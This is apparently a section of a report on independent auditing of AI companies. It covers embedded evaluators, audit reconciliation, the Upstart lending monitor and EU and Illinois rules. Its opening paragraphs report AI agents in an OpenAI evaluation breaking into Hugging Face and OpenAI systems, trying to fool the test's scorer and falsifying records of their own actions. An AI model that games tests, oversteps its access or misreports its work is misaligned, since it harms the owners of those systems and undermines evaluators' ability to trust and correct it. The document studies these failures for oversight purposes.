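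The reports also differ on motive, though mostly in emphasis. OpenAI names agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI mentions the scorer too, but further down in its summary. The difference matters to anyone who relies on such tests, because a model that tries to fool the scorer in one test may do so in others. The outsiders also found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small experiments, and OpenAI's summary doesn't mention them.

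The self-audit revealed more about the company's own conduct. OpenAI reported that one of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these failures. Wijk and colleagues could not have investigated them, because the agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

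Because of these exclusions, no outsider checked some of OpenAI's more reassuring claims. The company says that its system for monitoring models' reasoning, as it stood in August, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. By August, however, OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring methods, so the system may still miss attacks the company has not studied. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

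The outside investigators also could not query the model that drove the attack, which OpenAI had shut off from its own researchers as well. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search them directly. Their review covered events only up to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut the agents off, although the agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure until 19 July.

The volume of material was as much an obstacle as any restriction. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (roughly, word fragments), so the three researchers had AI agents do much of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could have lied to them without their noticing. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the general point in its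 title.

OpenAI set most of the terms. It chose the dates and requested one of the seven questions, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It also limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, whereas the researchers' private report to the company had more than 100. In return, the researchers could describe the terms and print a statement at the top saying that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't see the missing material, but they know the researchers did not think it would overturn the findings.

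The outsiders filled at least one gap in the company's account. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues don't reproduce it either, but they report that it included clear instructions on which method to use and a warning that any other would count as a failure. So the agents can't have thought their shortcuts were allowed.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

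The OpenAI investigation was an early example of an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. It dates the first embedded assessment of an AI company to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

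That result is good evidence that an outsider can find faults a company's staff missed. It doesn't show how many remain, because one person examined only part of one system.

Company heads made larger promises in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

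Anthropic has begun to carry out its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the arrangement as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz found that claim plausible. The accord's promise is easier to keep because a company can work with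 an independent evaluator without giving it the same access as an employee.

### Who decides what the public learns

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators work inside companies continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would review each report before publication and could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unflattering. Evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to tell the evaluators why.

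OpenAI's terms in August met some of these conditions. The statement on redactions roughly matched the proposal, but OpenAI's right to remove any non-public information was much broader than proposed. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public at first, so a company could use such a right to block nearly any finding.

In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several organisations and encourage them to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees. Readers would then learn about disputes that the parties might otherwise have settled in private.

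In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes building each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. If OpenAI claimed, for instance, that its monitors cover every internal test, an evaluator could look for a test they missed. Such a specific claim is easier to settle than whether a company is safe in general. But a company could leave out claims it expects to fail, so evaluators would also need the freedom to propose claims to test.

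### Security, secrets and cost

The usual objection to deep access is that secrets may leak. Even with grey-box access, evaluators may be able to work out a model's size from its output probabilities. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A dishonest evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack.

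Evaluators who work in a company's office may overhear things unrelated to their task. But the company can supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and stop them from taking files home more easily than if they connected remotely. Charnock, Williams and colleagues think such measures, which other industries already use, can deal with most of these risks. That is plausible for documents, but an evaluator who has learned a competitor's training method will still remember it.

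Deep access also takes money and staff time. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in six days and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth while the company was still dealing with the incident. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would reduce the burden. A quarterly report on a whole company would still need far more than three people, especially if they relied less on AI agents for the reading.

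Companies may also fear what evaluators will find. Clear rules on publication and redaction can limit the legal risk, but a company that expects embarrassing findings still has a reason to refuse evaluators access.

### Whether companies respond to what outsiders find

Access has little practical value if companies ignore the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies responded. It covered 449 reports on advanced AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse and might point to a safety hazard under the companies' own published frameworks.

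Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company explicitly linked to the finding.

This definition is strict, and a company could fail to meet it even after fixing the problem. It might not disclose a repair because a public description would help attackers find similar weaknesses. It might fix the fault in its next model without crediting anyone. OpenAI corrected GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's test with dangerous DNA orders, for example, but the correction would count only if OpenAI itself had published it and attributed it to the finding. Some of the 154 findings may also have been mistaken, in which case there was nothing to fix.

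The study therefore gives a minimum for the share of findings that companies acted on. Companies documented a response to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. If they had silently fixed half of the other 154, the true share would be about 57%, but the public record would look the same as if they had ignored all 154. A documented response doesn't prove that the problem went away, either. The study concludes that there is limited public evidence that companies consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify.

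The sample consists of published reports, so it misses findings kept private by confidentiality agreements. Companies may have responded better to those, since private warnings give them time to act, or worse, since outsiders didn't know about the findings. One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, also worked on both proposals for wider access described above. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but deciding whether a response was "proportionate" took judgement, and a company's staff might have judged some cases differently.

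The study found even less evidence that governments responded. It found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

### How independent the evaluators are

As evaluators have moved closer to AI companies, people have begun to question their independence. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) raises this concern about the whole field, and *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

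Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. No embedded evaluator could meet the operational part if it were taken literally, because the host company supplies the data, the models and permission to enter the building. The standard makes more sense as a warning against depending so heavily on one company that the evaluator couldn't continue without it.

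In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum asked in its letter that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture is paid to help businesses and governments deploy AI, so it would fail that condition if much of this work involved Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and says embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it.

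METR's policy of refusing payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, and METR used the $400,000 in free credits for the investigation, not as income. But without such credits, an evaluator would have had to raise the money elsewhere or read far fewer transcripts, so a company that provides them has some influence over how thorough an audit can be.

Staff moves between evaluators and AI companies can also weaken independence, because an evaluator who hopes to work for the host company has a reason to be lenient. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests cooling-off periods, but to protect trade secrets. A rule for that purpose would mainly need to keep evaluators from joining the host's rivals, while a rule to protect independence would need to keep them from joining the host itself. Either rule could discourage applicants, since few people have the necessary expertise and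 AI companies want to hire them too.

Reliance on continued access is the hardest conflict of interest to remove. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators after a serious incident. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. Wijk and colleagues also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

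The investigators' candour is a good reason to trust their factual findings, and it also helps readers see where to be careful. Tact is unlikely to have changed a count of 700 agents, but it could easily have affected which finding they put first. Their good relations with OpenAI also improved the evidence, since the company raised the limits on their use of its models and invited them back twice when they said their data were incomplete. A more hostile investigator might have written a blunter report based on only the first 285 transcripts.

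Embedding several evaluators in a company, as the AI Evaluator Forum proposes, would help if one of them was lenient with the company and another was not. It would help less if the company chose all of them, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old system, because they would all want to be invited back.

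## Ways of settling a disagreement between two audits

Better access gives an outside auditor better evidence, but the auditor and the company may still disagree about what the evidence means. The online lender Upstart gave data to a monitor that its critics had also accepted. After three years, Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two still disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up to approve more Black applicants.

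### Reconciliation, one change at a time

To reconcile two audits, each auditor first lists the choices behind their result, such as the version tested and the number of attempts. The auditors then agree on the claim in dispute. If a company calls its chatbot safe and a critic calls it dangerous, their claims are too vague to compare, but both could estimate how many of the same 500 harmful requests the chatbot helps with. Finally, the auditors start with one audit, change its choices one at a time to match the other's, and record how much the result changes at each step.

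In an invented example, the company reports a failure rate of 2% and the outside auditor reports 20%. The company tested the latest version in its app, made each request once and counted only complete answers as failures. The outside auditor tested an older version without the app's filter, made each request up to three times and counted partial answers as failures too.

| Change to the company's test | Failure rate | Points added |
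|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | |
| Use the older version | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| Turn off the filter | 5% | 2.5 |
| Count partial help as a failure | 10% | 5 |
| Allow three attempts | 20% | 10 |

The extra attempts seem to explain more than half of the 18-point gap only because they were added last. In this example, the version change multiplies the failure rate by 1.25, and each of the other changes doubles it. If the auditors had allowed three attempts first, the rate would have risen by two points, from 2% to 4%. Reporting each change as a multiple avoids this problem, because the extra attempts double the rate whenever they are added.

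Expressing each change's effect on the failure rate as a single multiple doesn't help if one change alters the effect of another. Suppose the app locks an account after the filter blocks a request. Extra attempts may then leave the failure rate unchanged with the filter on but double it with the filter off. The auditors should report both effects.

Auditors who want a single figure for each choice can average its effect over every possible order of changes, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. Four changes can be made in 24 orders, and covering them all requires 16 different test setups. In the example, the average attributes 1.9 points to the change in version and 5.4 to each of the other three changes. This is a reasonable way to divide up the gap, but the answer may not justify running 16 tests instead of five.

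Reconciliation is also a good way to find mistakes. If the company's test had reached only 14% after all four changes, six points would remain unexplained. With 500 requests in each test, that gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. One of the auditors probably made an error or a choice that is missing from the list.

The procedure can resolve disagreements caused by differences in method if the company has kept the old version and the outsider shares the requests. It can't settle whether partial help should count as a failure.

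### Upstart and the price of a Howard degree

Upstart's software helps banks decide whether to lend to someone and at what interest rate, using the applicant's education as well as credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published quotes it had requested on Upstart's website for a $30,000 loan, changing only the applicant's college. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) reports that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black college, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University.

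Upstart replied that the group had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months, using one person's credit report. Both the report and Upstart's model had changed in that time, and Upstart attributed about half of the price differences to those changes. If the same share applied to the Howard quote, about $1,750 remained unexplained. The group answered that the credit score had not changed in any relevant way during its study period. Requesting all the quotes on the same day would have removed this source of doubt.

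Upstart's self-audits, which it reported to the federal consumer finance regulator, had found no unlawful discrimination, but the company still changed how it used education. It had been sorting about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by incoming students' test scores, and over 95% of historically Black colleges were in the lower half. It switched to graduates' average income and adjusted the figures so that colleges with mostly minority students counted the same, on average, as other colleges.

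### A monitor both sides accepted

In December 2020 Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Their contract, published as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), dealt with several of the problems that weaken other outside audits:

- Upstart paid up to $1.75 million, and the fee could not depend on the findings.
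- The monitor chose the tests after consulting both sides, and had the final say on its reports.
- Upstart had to supply the data the tests required, but could withhold source code that the monitor didn't need.
- Upstart could dismiss the monitor only for good cause, and both sides would have to agree on a replacement.

The last condition gave the monitor more security than auditors in Gujarat had when factories chose them. In return, the critics promised not to sue Upstart under the fair lending laws while the agreement lasted, unless it broke the terms or refused a recommendation. They also promised not to disparage a regulator's letter that gave Upstart some protection from enforcement. The public reports could not include Upstart's specific test results, so readers know which thresholds it missed but not by how much.

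### What the monitor found

The monitor's main measure was the approval rate for one group divided by the rate for another, much like the impact ratio in New York's hiring audits. The monitor treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to investigate. Upstart had no record of applicants' race, so the analysis used estimates based on their surnames and where they lived.

In November 2021, Relman Colfax's second report found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 0.90 times the rate for white applicants. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but the ratio was above the 0.90 threshold. The monitor didn't consider the difference in interest rates large for any group. No single input to the model appeared to be a proxy for race, though the monitor couldn't rule out that combinations of inputs were.

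Upstart's internal figures for the same quarter also put the ratio for Black applicants below 0.90, so the two sides' numbers largely agreed, as ProPublica's and Northpointe's had. The monitor did not accuse Upstart of breaking the law, because a low ratio doesn't show whether a fairer model would work as well. It deliberately did not adjust for creditworthiness, since a measure such as a credit score can itself contribute to the disparity. Upstart called the disparities "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

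The monitor then searched for a model that would turn down fewer Black applicants without losing much accuracy. In September 2022 Relman Colfax's third report compared two candidates with Upstart's existing model:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in Upstart's error measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

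Model 4 would have brought every group's approval ratio to at least 0.90, but the monitor thought it lost too much accuracy. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. The profit estimates are rough because they assume the existing model predicts perfectly, which the monitor knew was false.

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so neither candidate was an alternative to the model in use. The monitor instead recommended a method for finding fairer models.

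### The point they could not settle

By March 2024, when Relman Colfax's final report came out, Upstart had adopted the 0.90 threshold for deciding when to look for a fairer model, but had not accepted the monitor's rule for deciding when such a model is accurate enough. Upstart and its critics acknowledged in a joint announcement (Upstart, 2024) that the monitoring had ended in an impasse.

To see how the two rules differ, suppose the existing model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points on five batches of loans, and a fairer model has errors of 484, 496, 505, 514 and 526 on the same batches. Their average errors are 500 and 505 points.

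Upstart compares the models batch by batch. The fairer model is worse by 4, 6, 5, 4 and 6 points, an average of 5 with a standard error of 0.45. This is strong evidence that it is less accurate, so Upstart would reject it.

The monitor looks at how much the existing model's average error might vary. The standard error of that average is about 7 points, so the monitor accepts any fairer model with an average error up to about 507. The monitor argued that Upstart had already accepted this much uncertainty when it started using the existing model.

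Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another. But with enough data, it will detect a loss too small to matter, and the monitor feared that lenders who required equal accuracy would rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model. The monitor's rule allows for small losses, but its limit depends on the number of batches, which has nothing to do with how much money a lender can afford to lose. The limit for Upstart was 10 points with five batches, and would have been closer to 5 with fifteen. Ordinary variation can also go in either direction, whereas a less accurate model costs money on average.

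One experiment gave the monitor some support. A fairer model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the period used to train both, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. The monitor advised caution, partly because data from that later quarter had helped select the fairer model.

The two sides could have set a limit in money instead, for example by accepting any model that cost lenders less than 2% of expected profit. They would still have had to agree on the 2%. American law doesn't settle the matter, and the monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

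The agreement removed most of the disagreement caused by poor access and different measures, but the parties still disagreed about who should bear the burden of making the model fairer. It also left the original accusation unresolved, because the monitor took no position on the Howard quotes, tested only the model Upstart had already changed, and did not measure the effect of those changes.

### Adversarial collaboration

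Auditors usually start trying to reconcile their findings when both sides have published and know which answer suits them. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on a test and how they will interpret its possible results before they run it, often with a neutral referee's help, and then publish the result together.

One such collaboration concerned money and happiness. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. They proposed that both findings could be partly right if happiness stopped rising with income only for an unhappy minority, and they tested this on Killingsworth's data.

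*Income and emotional well-being* (2023), a joint paper by Kahneman and Killingsworth, confirmed that among the least happy people, happiness levelled off as income rose. Among happier people it kept rising, and in the happiest group it rose faster at high incomes. Both men revised their earlier conclusions. Kahneman's study had used yes-or-no questions that couldn't distinguish between degrees of happiness, so it overstated the levelling off. Killingsworth had looked at averages, which hid the levelling off among the unhappy minority.

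A company and its critic could agree on a method before either knows the result, including how many attempts a tester gets and what counts as a harmful answer. Neither could then pick the most favorable of 20 analyses or wait for an unfavorable result before objecting to the method. OpenAI and Anthropic took a step in this direction in 2025 when they tested each other's models, but each company used its own tests.

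Two sides that agree in advance can still share a mistaken assumption. If both wrongly expect a model to behave the same way in tests as in real use, they can sign a joint report that is wrong. A company facing a lawsuit also has a harder time admitting a mistake than a professor does, and a company can decline to take part.

### Europe's joint pay assessments

A law can require the two sides to work together, or settle part of the argument itself, as Europe did when it made a drive on public roads part of car certification. The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 uses the first approach. An employer must assess pay jointly with workers' representatives if three conditions hold:

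- The average pay of women and men differs by at least 5% in some category of workers doing the same work or work of equal value.
- The employer has not justified the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria.
- The employer has not corrected it within six months of reporting it.

The directive gave member states until 7 June 2026 to write these rules into national law. Employers with at least 150 workers must file their first pay reports by 7 June 2027. They have six months to make corrections, so the first compulsory assessments are unlikely before the end of that year, unless a country has set earlier dates.

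The joint assessment gives workers' representatives information that the plaintiffs at Google had to go to court to get. It also requires the two sides to work together to find the reasons for a gap. But they may still disagree about whether job levels or performance ratings are objective, which was the hardest question in the Google dispute.

The 5% trigger does not account for chance. If a category has 15 men and 15 women, and individual pay typically differs from the average by about 10%, a firm that pays both fairly will show a gap of at least 5%, favoring either men or women, about one time in six. A firm that pays women 4% less in every such category could stay below the trigger in most of them.

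### Outside testing under the EU's AI code

Companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI models can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote its clause on outside testing, which requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The clause has exceptions, including one for a company that searches early for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The Act gave the European Commission power to fine makers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

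This clause, which covers testing of the model itself, makes it harder for a company to rely only on staff who share the same blind spots. But the company still appoints the evaluators, and two sets of tests make disagreements about methods more likely. If the company's staff fail to get a dangerous answer and the outsiders succeed, someone has to find out whether the outsiders used a different version of the model or tried harder.

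### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring outside audits of AI companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar laws, but they don't require outside audits. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports.

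The duty applies to developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company that large, $3 million is less than 0.6% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

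Under the Illinois requirements described in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report. It is unclear how detailed that summary will be, and an annual audit could be out of date within weeks. Embedded assessments can run continuously, so they have an advantage in staying current.

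### Keeping promises and being safe

Crowell & Moring describe the Illinois audits as examining the risks of models and the measures against them. Charnock and colleagues quote narrower wording from the act, which requires an "independent audit of compliance" with one of its sections. That section requires developers, among other things, to publish a safety framework describing how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor checking compliance may have to read the company's risk assessments, but that is different from trying to make the model do something dangerous.

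Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for hacking ability, with one attempt per task. It runs the tests, the model fails every task, and the company releases it. A compliance auditor would correctly report that the company kept its promise. An outside tester who allowed 100 attempts might get the model to break into a well-protected computer. The two reports would not conflict, although a headline about a "passed audit" would make them seem to. A company with a harmless model could also fail a compliance audit by skipping a test it had promised.

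Compliance audits can still find problems that tests of a model would miss, such as the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, if the company has promised to prevent them.

The usefulness of these audits will depend on what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure written commitments, so a company could be doing better or worse in practice. But the commitments are often too vague to tell whether a company has kept them. Google DeepMind, for instance, promises external evaluations "as appropriate" in its framework.

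Compliance audits could encourage companies to make vaguer promises. A promise to give outside testers "appropriate" time with every model is much harder to break than a promise of at least 20 working days, so lawyers who want to avoid a failed audit have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. Auditors could counter this by listing the commitments that were too vague to check and any that the company had weakened since the previous year. The list would help readers only if it appeared in the published summary.
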